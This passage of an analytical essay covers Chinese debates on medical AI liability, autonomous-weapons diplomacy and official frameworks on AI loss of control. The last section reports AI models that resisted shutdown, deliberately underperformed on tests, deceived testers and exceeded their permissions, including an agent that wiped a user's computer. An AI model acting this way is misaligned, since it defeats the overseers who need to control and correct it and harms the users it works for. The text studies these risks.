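Under current law, the hospital pays if a court finds that its staff were at fault. Chi Zhang describes a patient who died in China after robot-assisted surgery for rectal cancer in 2023. Forensic experts found that the hospital had underestimated how ill the patient was and had not monitored the patient properly afterwards. The court held the hospital 50% liable. Chi Zhang criticizes the court for not working out how much the robot contributed, but most of the failures in this account were in the care after the operation, so the judges may have had no reason to examine the robot.

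Cases like the missed scan are harder. By Chi Zhang's standard for advisory AI, a doctor who blindly follows the program is responsible for the result. But the hospital told the doctor which scans to read and allowed six hours for the work instead of 50. Blaming only the doctor would be unfair, and Chi Zhang notes the WHO's concern that doctors could become scapegoats for technical decisions beyond their control.

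The Supreme People's Court's opinion of September 2026, published eight months after Chi Zhang's article, gives judges a better starting point, namely what the user could foresee and control. The doctor could foresee that the program would sometimes miss a patient, but had little control over it. The managers who chose the workflow had both foresight and control.

### What patients must be told

Chinese law on informing patients has become stricter since the 1990s. Rules from 1994 required hospitals to obtain both the patient's agreement and a relative's signature for surgery and other special procedures, so in practice doctors mostly informed the family. The Tort Liability Law of 2009 required doctors to explain risks and alternatives and obtain written consent. The Civil Code of 2020 replaced "written" consent with "explicit" consent, because a signature on a form does not prove that the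 patient has understood it.

Article 1219 of the Civil Code requires doctors to explain the patient's condition and the medical measures they are taking. For surgery and special examinations or treatments, they must also explain the risks and alternatives and obtain explicit consent. "Special" includes anything risky, experimental or very expensive for the patient. In an emergency, if doctors cannot obtain the wishes of the patient or close relatives, Article 1220 allows treatment with the approval of the head of the hospital or an authorised deputy.

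In research cited by Chi Zhang, failure to inform was the second most common cause of medical disputes, accounting for 13.72% of them.

Neither the 2017 norms nor the 2022 rules make clear whether a patient must be told that AI read a scan. The 2017 norms require signed consent when AI-assisted diagnosis involves an invasive test, but only because the test is invasive. The 2022 rules require that patients be told the risks of online care and consent to it, but the article that sets this requirement does not mention AI.

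Chi Zhang thinks doctors could go wrong in two ways. They might present AI's advice as their own, or they might protect themselves by listing every technical risk, which would frighten patients without helping them choose. Chi Zhang prefers a standard from the Australian case of Rogers, under which doctors should tell a patient what an ordinary patient would consider important and whatever that patient in particular is known to care about.

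For the 883 people with unflagged scans, the most important fact is probably that no doctor has looked at their scan. Many would want to know this, but the hospital might be reluctant to tell them because some would then ask for a doctor to check it.

The duty to inform can therefore also help check whether the doctor who signs has reviewed the case. For advisory AI, Chi Zhang would require doctors to explain and record why they adopted or rejected each suggestion. A doctor who had never opened the scan would have no such reason to write down. Hospitals would then have to give doctors time to form a view or admit that the software was working alone.

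If doctors had to write down reasons for 1,000 scans, many of the scans would take longer to explain than to read. A reasonable compromise would be to require individual reasons when the doctor disagrees with the program or when the result leads to treatment, and to give other patients a short, honest statement of who or what read their scan.

### What doctors think

The best evidence on doctors' views comes from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Portraying Ethical Risks of Medical AI*. They interviewed 36 experts, including 20 clinicians and 11 ethicists, and sorted the risks the experts mentioned into 15 kinds. They then turned these into a questionnaire, which 600 doctors in 19 provinces completed between June and August 2024, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

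| Statement, in brief | Doctors who agreed |
|---|---|
| Commercial use of patient data infringes patients' rights | 76.0% |
| Misdiagnosis by AI leaves it unclear who is accountable | 75.7% |
| Storing data for AI risks leaks | 72.8% |
| Uncertainty about AI raises doubts among patients and families | 72.3% |
| Collecting data for AI violates privacy | 67.3% |
| AI treatment errors endanger lives | 52.2% |
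| AI diagnostic errors delay treatment | 51.3% |
| AI threatens doctors' job security | 41.0% |

About as many of the doctors saw a risk in liability as in patient data, and considerably fewer saw one in medical errors. The doctors may think that they can catch most errors but cannot do much about the law. These figures do not measure how strongly they felt about each risk.

On two further questions, 49.5% and 55.8% agreed that AI erodes autonomy, which Zhang and colleagues define as the ability of doctors and patients to make their own decisions. Doctors are divided about whether AI weakens their standing, even though ethicists often treat this as one of the main dangers.

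Doctors with specialised training in AI perceived more risk in it than those with none, and the difference was largest for autonomy. Training may teach doctors to notice problems, or worried doctors may be more likely to seek training. The survey was taken at a single point in time, so its results are consistent with either explanation.

The sizes of such differences are also uncertain. Doctors with up to 15 years' experience reportedly scored 4.372 points higher than more experienced doctors on whether AI damages trust between doctors and patients, which is hard to believe because each question had a five-point scale.

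Zhang and colleagues recruited the 600 doctors through partner hospitals, WeChat groups and invitations from colleagues rather than at random, so doctors with an interest in AI may have been more likely to take part. Still, 45.2% had received no training in AI and 55.2% had used it in their clinical work, so some were probably using it without having learned how it fails.

Zhang Daqing, a historian of medicine at Peking University, told reporters covering the Hefei meeting that Chinese medical staff are highly aware of AI and expect a lot from it but use it little. The survey only partly supports this. More than half of the doctors had used AI at least once, but only 21.7% said they were familiar with it.

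Zhang Daqing's account of trust is more useful. He thinks medical staff's trust in AI depends on whether it performs well and reduces their workload, but also on whether the law settles who is liable and the hospital has a way to share the risk and tolerate honest mistakes. The last condition matters for control because a doctor who expects to be punished whenever disagreeing with the program turns out badly will learn to agree with it.

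### What hospitals have in place

Much of this depends on hospitals, and many seem unprepared. In the same survey, 101 doctors (16.8%) said their hospital had an ethics review procedure for AI, 225 (37.5%) said it had none, and 274 (45.7%) did not know. These figures count doctors, and several may work at the same hospital. The "don't know" group is perhaps more worrying, because a procedure that staff have never heard of is unlikely to help them when a program goes wrong.

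Liu Junrong of Guangzhou Medical University, who also spoke to *China Science Daily* about the meeting, wants ethics to be a "navigator" for technology rather than a brake. In Liu's view, an ethics committee's approval achieves little unless researchers follow the approved plan. Liu also applies the term "value alignment", unusually, to the aims of the people who develop medical technology. If they put profit ahead of patients' interests, a doctor's final decision comes too late to correct the design.

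After many hospitals had begun installing models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, experts from nearly 30 institutions published a consensus in 中国医学伦理学, *医疗机构部署DeepSeek专家共识* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It advises hospitals to begin by asking whether they have a medical need for the model and the technical capacity to run it, and to assess the legal and ethical risks. During installation, they should prepare their data, choose a suitable model and train staff. Afterwards, they should monitor the model's performance and have a plan for emergencies.

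In the screening example, the hospital would sample unflagged scans in the third stage. This form of human control could reveal missed patients, which a doctor's signature cannot do. However, the consensus is expert advice that hospitals are free to ignore.

### What the public wants

Patients' views are less well documented. For *How public discourse on medical AI shapes governance expectations*, Jiang, Wei and colleagues (2025) collected 12,356 posts about medical AI published on the social media site Weibo between January 2022 and December 2024. A program sorted the posts into eight topics and scored the emotions in them. AI-assisted diagnosis and treatment produced the strongest feelings, and more of these were positive than negative.

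Two researchers then studied 1,000 of the posts by hand. They found that people admired AI's speed but thought it lacked empathy and could not explain its decisions. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the public "overwhelmingly" wants doctors and AI to work together, with doctors keeping final authority over medical decisions. A smaller group expected AI to take a more dominant role as it improves.

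"Overwhelmingly" is difficult to check, because Jiang and colleagues do not report how many of the 1,000 posts expressed this view. Their search method may also have affected the result, because they used hashtags such as "Will AI replace doctors?", which invite people to defend doctors. Some of the posts were not about being a patient, since one of the eight topics was investment and the stock market.

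The study therefore supports the conclusion that many people who discuss medical AI online want a doctor in charge, but it does not show what they think that doctor should do. Someone who wants doctors to have the final say might be content with a doctor's signature, or might be appalled to learn that nobody had read their scan. Researchers could survey people about what they expect the doctor to do and how much longer they would wait for a doctor to check.

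Weibo's users are also disproportionately urban and well educated. Jiang and colleagues expect that older and rural people would value a doctor's own diagnosis even more, and might see AI as a way for doctors to do less for them. Many of these people depend on the village clinics that are supposed to have AI assistance by 2030.

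## Human control of weapons in Chinese policy and scholarship

States both regulate and use autonomous weapons, whereas a hospital that uses AI can be regulated by the state and held to those rules by a court. The people most at risk from these weapons are usually on the other side of a war. Chinese officials have explained their views mostly in Geneva, where governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This treaty restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

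### From broad objections to five features

China at first had broad objections to lethal autonomous weapons. In *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016), it doubted that they could tell soldiers from civilians and said they could not weigh the likely harm to civilians against the military gain (proportionality). It also thought they would make wars cheaper and more frequent, and that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for their use. China therefore supported a binding protocol like the existing one on blinding lasers.

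In the same paper, China rejected "meaningful human control" as too vague to define the human role. Gerald Mako, in *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026), explains the phrase as requiring people to keep enough oversight, judgement and accountability over a weapon's critical functions, especially choosing and attacking targets. The objection is fair, because "enough" could mean ten minutes studying a target or two seconds approving it.

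In April 2018 China proposed its own definition. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes the five features it gave:

- **Lethality:** the weapon can kill.
- **Autonomy:** no human intervenes in or controls any part of the task.
- Impossibility of termination: once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
- **Indiscriminate effect:** it kills and maims whatever the conditions, setting or target.
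- **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

At a meeting a few days later, China called for a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, 84 countries attended. China's delegates stressed that the ban should cover only use, which would leave countries free to develop and make the weapons. Kania points out that on the same day the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

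### A loitering weapon with a recall button

A loitering weapon is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. An army might have one that searches for enemy radars and attacks them without human approval, but that an operator can call back any time before it hits.

| Feature in the 2018 definition | Does this weapon have it? |
|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes, it carries explosives |
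| Autonomy | Doubtful, since the operator can intervene throughout the flight |
| Impossibility of termination | No, the operator can recall it |
| Indiscriminate effect | No, it attacks only what its software identifies as a radar |
| Evolution | No, its software does not change in flight |

Kania objects that even a simple failsafe for malfunctions would put a weapon outside the definition. The recall button also puts a weapon outside it, even if no one is watching the screen.

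Removing the button would not bring the drone under the ban either. It would then clearly have the first three features, but it would still search for only one kind of target and would not learn. If it mistook the equipment on an ambulance for a radar, it would kill the people inside and still not meet the definition, because misidentifying a target is different from attacking regardless of target.

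China's proposed ban would cover a weapon only if it attacked indiscriminately, could not be stopped and evolved in ways its makers did not expect. Few commanders would want such a weapon, since it might attack their own troops. The laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate attacks, so the ban would add little to them.

The Chinese military has used a much wider definition. Kania cites its 2011 dictionary of military terms, which defines an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The radar-hunting drone easily fits this definition, whether or not it has a button.

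### The papers of 2021 and 2022

In December 2021 China submitted a position paper on military AI in general, as CGTN's *China submits position paper on regulating military application of AI* (2021) reports. Its envoy, Li Song, said that China opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority" or to undermine other countries' sovereignty, according to SCMP's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*. The position paper called for humans to remain ultimately responsible, much as the civilian Ethical Norms did that September. It contained principles for governments but no new test for which weapons to ban.

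China's working paper of July 2022 divided autonomous weapons into two groups. "Unacceptable" weapons have the five features China listed in 2018, and the paper suggested an international legal instrument to prohibit them. "Acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous but must always remain under human control. They must comply with the laws of war, including the rules on distinction and proportionality, and people must be able to suspend them at any time.

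The second group is the more useful part of the proposal because it sets conditions that a real weapon could fail. However, some weapons fit neither group. A radar-hunting drone without a recall button does not qualify as acceptable, because nobody can suspend it, but it also lacks two of the five features that define an unacceptable weapon. Mako reads those features as cumulative, so a weapon missing any one of them would be regulated rather than banned. China does not say what should happen to a weapon that fits neither group.

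The power to suspend a weapon "at any time" closely resembles the right to halt an AI system in the Ethical Norms. Both are easy to grant in a document but can be hard to use in practice. If an enemy jams the radio link, the operator can't recall the weapon. Even with a perfect link, an operator whose 20 drones all find targets within the same minute has little time to consider each one, much like the doctor who signs a thousand scans. The average is three seconds per target.

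In 2022 China left each country to choose its own measures for reducing such risks, a change from 2016, when it complained that countries' reviews of new weapons varied and had no binding force. A protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires China to review its own new weapons, but Mako says that China, like other major powers, reveals very little about how it does so. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check whether a Chinese recall button works.

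Seven European countries proposed a similar division in the same year. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, they wanted to outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate other autonomous weapons. Their proposed ban had fewer conditions than China's and might well cover the drone without a button, although a government could argue that the officer who launched it was exercising control.

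### The Chinese reply

Chinese delegates deny that their definition is narrow. In an interview study quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a post on an online forum, they said that rapid progress could soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in advanced countries such as the United States.

This was a reasonable prediction about technology, and AI agents now carry out long tasks without supervision. But it answers only part of the criticism. A weapon with no human oversight has the second feature on China's list, but its makers could still add an off switch and restrict it to a particular type of target. The delegates would also need to explain why anyone would build a weapon with the other features.

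China argued more convincingly in its 2022 paper that autonomy in one step of an attack, such as observing, deciding or acting, need not make a weapon indiscriminate. A reconnaissance drone, for example, can fly itself without choosing whom to kill. A general ban might therefore weaken legitimate defence and restrict peaceful uses of the same technology. China also thought that broader talks would produce more disagreements and make any result less likely.

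The protocol on blinding lasers gives this argument some support. It bans lasers designed to blind people permanently but does not ban other military lasers, so a narrow ban can be worth having. But unlike the weapons China would ban, blinding lasers were useful to armies, and several had been developing them. China could make its ban more useful by dropping the last two features. The ban would then cover lethal weapons that operate without human control and that nobody can stop, while reconnaissance drones would remain legal.

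Critics also suspect China's motives. Kania suggests that it may want to put pressure on the United States and other democracies, whose voters care more about such weapons, without restricting itself. She notes that the Chinese military treats international law partly as a way to restrict opponents. Such a motive would explain why China's proposal sounds strict yet bans little, but so would ordinary caution about whether rivals would keep an agreement.

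### The nuclear statement of 2024

China and the United States have found it easier to agree on nuclear weapons. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them.

This commitment is much simpler than the five features because it specifies what people must do and doesn't require anyone to classify the weapon. Letting a computer launch a nuclear missile without a human order would violate the commitment, even if the computer had an off switch and chose its targets carefully. A similar rule for the radar-hunting drone would require a person to approve each attack.

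The statement is not a treaty, though, and includes no inspections. It also covers only the decision itself. If an AI program falsely reports that enemy missiles will land in twelve minutes and a president orders a strike in response, a human has made the decision, but the program has largely determined the result. To have real control, the president would need advisers who could check the warning against other evidence in time.

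### "Meaningful human control" in the Chinese debate

Mako's claim that China has consistently insisted on meaningful human control (有意义的人类控制) is somewhat misleading. China called the phrase vague in 2016, and its 2022 paper used "human control" and "necessary human-machine interaction" instead. The omission of "meaningful" matters because an operator who has three seconds to press a recall button has some control, but few people would call it meaningful.

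Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, find "many shades of grey" in how China understands the relationship between people and these weapons. Kania gives an example from the armed forces, which seem fairly comfortable with people supervising a weapon "on the loop" rather than approving each attack. The 2022 paper's conditions for acceptable weapons fit this preference.

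For a wider view of the domestic debate, Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026), in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, surveyed official, military and academic sources. They identify three principles:

- Ethics should rest on the sovereignty of each state rather than on universal rules.
- Human control means control under the leadership of the Communist Party.
- Ambiguity is useful, because it allows China to cooperate with other countries while protecting its own security.

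They also find that Chinese writers actively debate the ethics of military AI. But since the three principles come from scholars as well as officials and soldiers, much of that debate seems to take place within the official framework.

The second principle changes who is meant to hold human control. In the Western debate, meaningful control usually rests with an operator or commander who can judge a particular attack. Under Party-led control, it rests with an organisation, and an army could strengthen that control while giving individual soldiers less discretion. For example, if only headquarters could recall the radar-hunting drone, the Party would have firm control over it, but a nearby soldier who saw the ambulance could not call it off.

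Party control could also limit weapons' autonomy in practice. Kania argues that China's military command is highly centralised and hesitates to trust its own officers with much independence, let alone machines. On this view, the armed forces would avoid unpredictable weapons regardless of any treaty. But Kania was writing in 2018, and she also reasoned that AI was still too unreliable to be an advantage in battle. That reason has weakened as AI has improved, and a commander who expects the enemy to jam radio links has a strong motive to let weapons act alone.

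Philosophers differ in how close they are to the official position. Yuan Wei's view that capitalist rivalry produces intelligent weapons is fairly close to Li Song's complaint about countries seeking military superiority. Zhao Tingyang is further away because his call for global political cooperation is hard to reconcile with an ethics based on state sovereignty.

Jurists face a version of the responsibility gap. The laws of war hold commanders responsible for unlawful attacks, but Mako argues that accountability is harder to assign when a weapon is largely autonomous and people have only what China calls "appropriate" involvement. If a drone hits an ambulance, the operator can blame the software and the commander can blame the operator. China insists that human beings are ultimately responsible, but this does not settle which person should be tried.

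### China and the Geneva conference of November 2026

In October 2025, before the conference, China told a UN committee that it would support negotiating a binding agreement "when the conditions are mature", meaning after countries had agreed on a definition and scope. The following month, 156 countries backed a UN resolution calling for urgent action towards such an agreement. Mako reports that the United States and Russia voted against the resolution and China abstained.

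In a working paper of 27 November 2025, China asked members of the weapons convention to keep deciding by consensus and to balance military needs with humanitarian concerns. It wanted the expert group on autonomous weapons to continue its discussions and make substantive progress as early as possible, but set no deadline.

The expert group finished its work in September 2026. Xinhua, citing a Washington Post investigation, told Chinese readers that American and Russian diplomats had removed several safeguards from the text on the last day. These included requirements that weapons behave predictably and reliably, and that people review targets chosen by AI before an attack. Each country had brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. The report did not mention China's position. The deleted rule on targets was stricter than the conditions in China's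 2022 paper, which require that a person be able to stop the weapon but not that anyone review its targets.

At the November conference, most countries initially supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the text became weaker overnight. Russia rejected the word "negotiate", and by 3.30 a.m. on 21 November "elaborate" had replaced it. A reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" had also disappeared. The countries agreed to elaborate an instrument by consensus, without deciding whether it would be binding.

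Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blamed military powers such as Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Neither this report nor Løvold's attributes any of the changes to China. But as a member of the convention, China could have blocked the decision, so it at least accepted the result.

The outcome suits China in most respects. The talks stay within the convention, where China can veto any definition broader than its own. China also avoids having to choose between joining the majority and openly opposing a treaty. But the agreement is weaker than China's own 2022 proposal in one respect, because that proposal included a narrow ban and the countries are no longer committed to including any ban.

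## Loss of control: from a philosophers' question to an official risk

The Geneva talks concern weapons that people deliberately build to act alone. Loss of control (失控, shikong) also covers AI that people can no longer direct, correct or stop, even though nobody intended this. When Zhao Tingyang warned in 2018 about machines that rewrite their own rules, loss of control was mostly a question for philosophers. In 2024 a national standards committee listed it as an AI risk, and by September 2026 the same committee was citing reports that parts of it had already happened.

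### Three versions of the safety framework

TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards under the guidance of the internet regulator, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* in 2024 to carry out the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. Loss of control comes last in the framework's list of risks, as the third of three "ethical risks". The committee warned that AI might one day acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to "seize control from humans".

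A table at the end of the framework matches every risk with technical countermeasures. For this risk it lists only one, efficient emergency controls for AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and fields that affect public safety or health. Elsewhere the committee advises users in these fields to keep AI under human control and to be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident.

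This advice would help a power company whose software had failed, but it would do little about an AI that had copied itself onto computers elsewhere, because the company could switch off only its own copy.

Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes the committee as saying it "cannot be excluded" that AI will make sudden leaps in intelligence and compete with humanity for control. The committee feared almost the same behaviour as in 2024, but it moved the risk into a new category, for AI's effects on society as a whole, and made preventing loss of control one of the framework's governing principles. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the change a "major leap", because the aim had widened from preventing particular risks to keeping the technology under human control.

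The measures also became more specific. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found two that deal directly with loss of control. The first is that people should keep the final decision at critical stages of an AI system's work, and the second is that developers should consider "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. A circuit breaker presumably stops a system automatically when some reading passes a limit, so it works when nobody is watching, but somebody has to choose the limit well. One-click control presumably needs a person to notice the problem and press the button.

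The committee also introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the level depends on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September 2026 and deals much more with AI agents.

| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
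|---|---|---|---|
| Place of loss of control | Last of the ethical risks | A governing principle, and a risk to society | Also related to technical flaws in today's models |
| What could happen | AI seizes control in the future | A sudden leap in intelligence leads to a struggle for control | Models take permissions without authorisation, deceive testers or refuse instructions |
| Main measures | Emergency controls in key sectors | Human final decision, circuit breakers, one-click control | Compulsory human approval of key decisions, a separate identity and limited permissions for each agent |

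The most important change in version 3.0 is that "behaviour that departs from expectations" (行为偏离预期) now appears in the list of technical flaws beside hallucination, the tendency of AI to make things up. The committee cites industry reports of models that carried on after users told them to shut down, and others that deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested. It also writes in the preface that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that people should watch whether this goes beyond what they can foresee and control.

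This makes part of the problem easier to work on. Engineers can test whether a model stops when told to, but not whether it has the self-awareness that worried the committee in 2024.

None of the three versions is binding, but Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law told 央视新闻 that the framework is still a yardstick regulators can use to judge a company. The framework can also lead to rules. Sheehan and Singer point out that TC260 drafted a plan for detailed standards only four months after version 1.0, and some of those standards were in force within the year, though these covered the labelling of AI-generated content. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that annual updates let the internet regulator keep its influence over AI without rushing out new binding rules.

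### How research institutes define and test it

In April 2025, between the first two versions, the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), a research institute of the industry ministry, gave loss of control a broader meaning. Its study of AI ethics and governance, *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (2025), lists loss of control as the last of five ethical risks, after violations of individual rights, discrimination, harm to society and unclear responsibility. CCID defines it as AI behaviour and effects that go beyond what people planned, understand and can control.

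CCID includes two different problems under this heading. The first is that people lose the ability to control AI, for instance because a system that learns by itself becomes unpredictable. The second is that people leave their thinking to machines, trust algorithms superstitiously and gradually lose the ability and the will to decide for themselves.

It makes sense to connect unpredictable AI behaviour with the loss of human judgement, because an off switch is of little use if nobody can judge when to press it. But the two problems need different remedies. Developers can test a model for unpredictable behaviour, while people need practice without AI to keep their judgement. CCID's proposals are too general to help much with either problem. They include a comprehensive AI law, software for companies to check their own compliance, and making a company's access to finance or government contracts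 depend on its ethics record.

The CCID team also consulted more than ten companies, including Huawei, Tencent and the security firm 360. The companies shared a wish for clearer, better coordinated rules that distinguish between uses of AI, but none of their shared requests was about loss of control. This may only reflect what company lawyers deal with every day, but it suggests that businesses were putting little pressure on regulators for stricter control. The CCID department behind the study advises the ministry on AI ethics rules, so its broad definition could influence policy directly before the review measures of 2026.

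Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, took a more technical approach. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of July 2025 treats loss of control as one kind of severe risk from the most advanced models, alongside misuse, accidents and damage to society. For each danger they wanted developers to set two thresholds:

- A yellow line is an early warning. A developer whose model crosses it should add safeguards and restrict who can use the model.
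- A red line marks a risk that nobody should accept. A developer whose model crosses it should suspend its development or release.

Models below the yellow line can go into ordinary use with continued monitoring. When the laboratory tested recent models that summer, none crossed a red line, but some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication or for strategic deception.

The yellow line is the most useful part of this system because it prompts developers to act while the model is still under control, whereas a circuit breaker works only after something has gone wrong. But both lines depend on accurate test results. If a model deliberately does worse when it recognises a test, as in the reports that TC260 cites, it could stay below the yellow line in tests while being well above it in use. Developers also have a commercial reason to set the lines high, and the framework is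 voluntary.

In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's think tank, added deception and loss of control to its safety tests, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. But in May 2026 Concordia AI reported from its own monitoring of advanced models that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

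### A minister's warning and the agent incidents

In a September 2026 article in a magazine of the internet regulator, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) summarises the article. Chen wanted a platform to monitor AI security and give early warnings, stricter security reviews, closer coordination between departments, and faster progress on laws for AI research, development and use.

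In China Daily's report, most of the dangers Chen lists come from people. Hostile forces use AI to spread political rumours, which he called a direct threat to "political, institutional and ideological security". Attackers use it to find weaknesses in computer systems more easily. Foreign intelligence agencies collect sensitive data, and some Chinese users give them more by entering secrets into foreign AI products. Chen also mentioned restrictions on technology exports, AI in warfare, and laws that cannot keep up with the technology. The report does not mention an AI escaping the control of the people who run it, although a monitoring platform could help detect one.

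Other Chinese experts were discussing this at the time. During 2026 several American companies had disclosed that AI agents being tested had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. On 27 September 央视新闻 broadcast a long programme about these incidents, after a United Nations scientific panel published a brief on the risk of humans losing control of AI.

Zeng Yi, now a professor at Renmin University, told the programme that AI had learned immoral ways of solving problems from human data. People sometimes use such means, he said, and the internet is full of examples. Nobody had corrected the AI's values well enough to stop it using them. He said the AI did not intend to hurt anyone, but its way of solving the problem was unacceptable, and this is the real risk of AI.

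Hu Naying, who works on AI safety at CAICT, focuses more on how companies train and score their models. In *AI越界警示* (2026), written for a Xinhua newspaper, Hu argues that a model may learn to exploit loopholes if developers reward it for finishing tasks and give too little attention to how it finishes them.

Both explanations could be true, but they lead to different remedies. If the problem comes from human examples, developers need to teach models better values. If it comes from rewards, even a model that seems to have good values may learn to cheat, so developers need to change what they reward. Hu also wants controls that do not depend on the model, such as physically or technically cutting off its network access instead of only telling it not to use the internet. Cutting off access is safer while nobody knows which explanation matters more, because it works whatever the model has learned.

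Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University drew a different lesson from the incidents. He said that experts used to discuss such risks mainly through thought experiments and scenarios, and that they now have real cases to investigate. At the UN meetings he attended, the demand that humans keep control had therefore become more concrete. He wanted governments to require four things:

- assessments whose strictness depends on a system's abilities, tools and setting
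- independent checks by outsiders who can see confidential information and have no ties to the company
- reports of serious incidents, including near misses
- limits on what a system may do, and proof that people can interrupt it and repair the damage

Including near misses is especially useful. Airlines learn a great deal from accidents that almost happened, and when an agent tries a forbidden action and fails, its developer gets the same kind of warning with little harm done.

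Liu Dian of Fudan University compared the main incident to a jailbreak, in which agents left the area people had set aside for them. He explained that an agent can break a goal into steps its users would never have thought of. Liu worried more about public services than about companies, and gave the example of an agent disrupting a city's traffic lights. He added that this was possible but might not happen soon.

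The coverage concentrated on foreign failures, much like the journal articles that Zhu counted. A Chinese example came up at a computing conference in October. In Li Xinling's report for *China Youth Daily* (2026), Xu Ke of Tsinghua describes how a student told an agent to work inside an isolated environment, but the agent used the student's own computer and wiped all the data on it.

Wei Tao, the chief technology security officer of Ant Group, told the same conference that he worries about attackers tricking agents, never about how bad an agent is, because agents are clever but naive and very easily misled. Such attacks are a serious danger for a payments company, but they do not explain cases in which nobody tricked the agent.

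One speaker offered four rules for agents, which Li summarises in a slogan. Agents must not set their own goals, approve their own evolution, expand their own resources or increase their own permissions. They may still plan, improve themselves, use resources and call on tools within limits that people set. The rules deal well with an agent that breaks out of a test, but they do not cover one that does harm inside its limits, such as the ambulance agent that neglected the villages.

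### How urgent is the danger?

Some Chinese experts treat loss of control as a near and separate danger. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI, warned at the 2025 World AI Conference that AI could escape control by repeatedly improving itself. In Wang Meihua's interviews for the overseas edition of *People's Daily* (*当技术挑战伦理，治理如何跟上？*, 2026), Zhang Weiwei of the China Institute of International Studies ranked loss of control above privacy, bias and deepfakes as the ethical problem that most deserves vigilance. She thinks everyone agrees that people must lead, but that countries are far from agreeing on where they need control, how much they need, and how to achieve it. Her most realistic example was autonomous weapons.

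In the same interviews, Liang Zheng of Tsinghua called loss of control an inherent risk of the technology and said we still lack effective remedies for it. He proposed that scientists find out why large models work, since aircraft became really safe only after people understood aerodynamics. Until scientists understand the models, he said, governments should put some kinds of AI off limits, as they have done with editing genes that children inherit.

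Others give priority to different problems. Around the end of 2025, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that artificial general intelligence could escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. *AI Safety in China #24* does not treat the ranking as a denial of the risk. Wei Kai, who heads CAICT's AI institute, told Wang Meihua that the pressing problems were fake content, people's growing habit of leaving decisions to machines, and emotional dependence on chatbots. Chen Yixin put political stability and espionage first. Philosophers are often blunter. Yuan Wei dismisses fears of AI rule, and some of Yang Qingfeng's opponents dismiss superintelligence altogether.

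Low near-term likelihood is a weak reason to give a risk low priority. A danger with a 1% chance each year has about an 18% chance of happening within 20 years, and good safeguards take years to develop. Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, makes a related argument in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, using the Chernobyl nuclear accident as a metaphor. Weng recommends that designers set safety thresholds, plan for the worst case and build in spare systems, instead of treating AI like any other social risk. The think tank also made its ranking before the agent incidents of 2026, which at least changed the evidence about what agents will do to complete a task.

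The argument for putting present harms first is stronger when money and attention are limited. Deepfake fraud already has victims, and a regulator who spends a year on self-replicating AI has less time for them. Some policies reduce both risks. Limiting an agent's permissions protects a shop's bank account today and would also make escape harder for a more capable system. Others mainly help with one. Research into whether models deceive their testers does much less for fraud victims, and teaching people to judge what they read online does nothing to contain an agent.

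Hu Naying takes a position between the two camps, writing that the incidents do not show that AI is generally out of control or conscious. In some of the tests, the developers had switched off safeguards that ordinary users would have, so the results do not directly show the risk in everyday use. In CAICT's own tests, however, advanced models also exceeded their authorisation under certain conditions. Hu concludes that safety measures are falling behind AI's abilities and that there is still time to act before the problem spreads.

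Economic growth competes with both kinds of concern. In version 3.0, as in earlier versions, TC260 calls innovation in AI the first priority (第一要务), and Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China gave more weight to development than to risk. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360, rejects the choice between development and safety. In *人类如何驾驭人工智能？* (2026), a set of interviews from *People's Daily*, he calls safety the precondition of development and wants people to confirm an agent's key actions. His company sells security software, so he has an interest in this view, but it is plausible for agents, because a bank is unlikely to give an agent access to its accounts if it cannot stop the agent.

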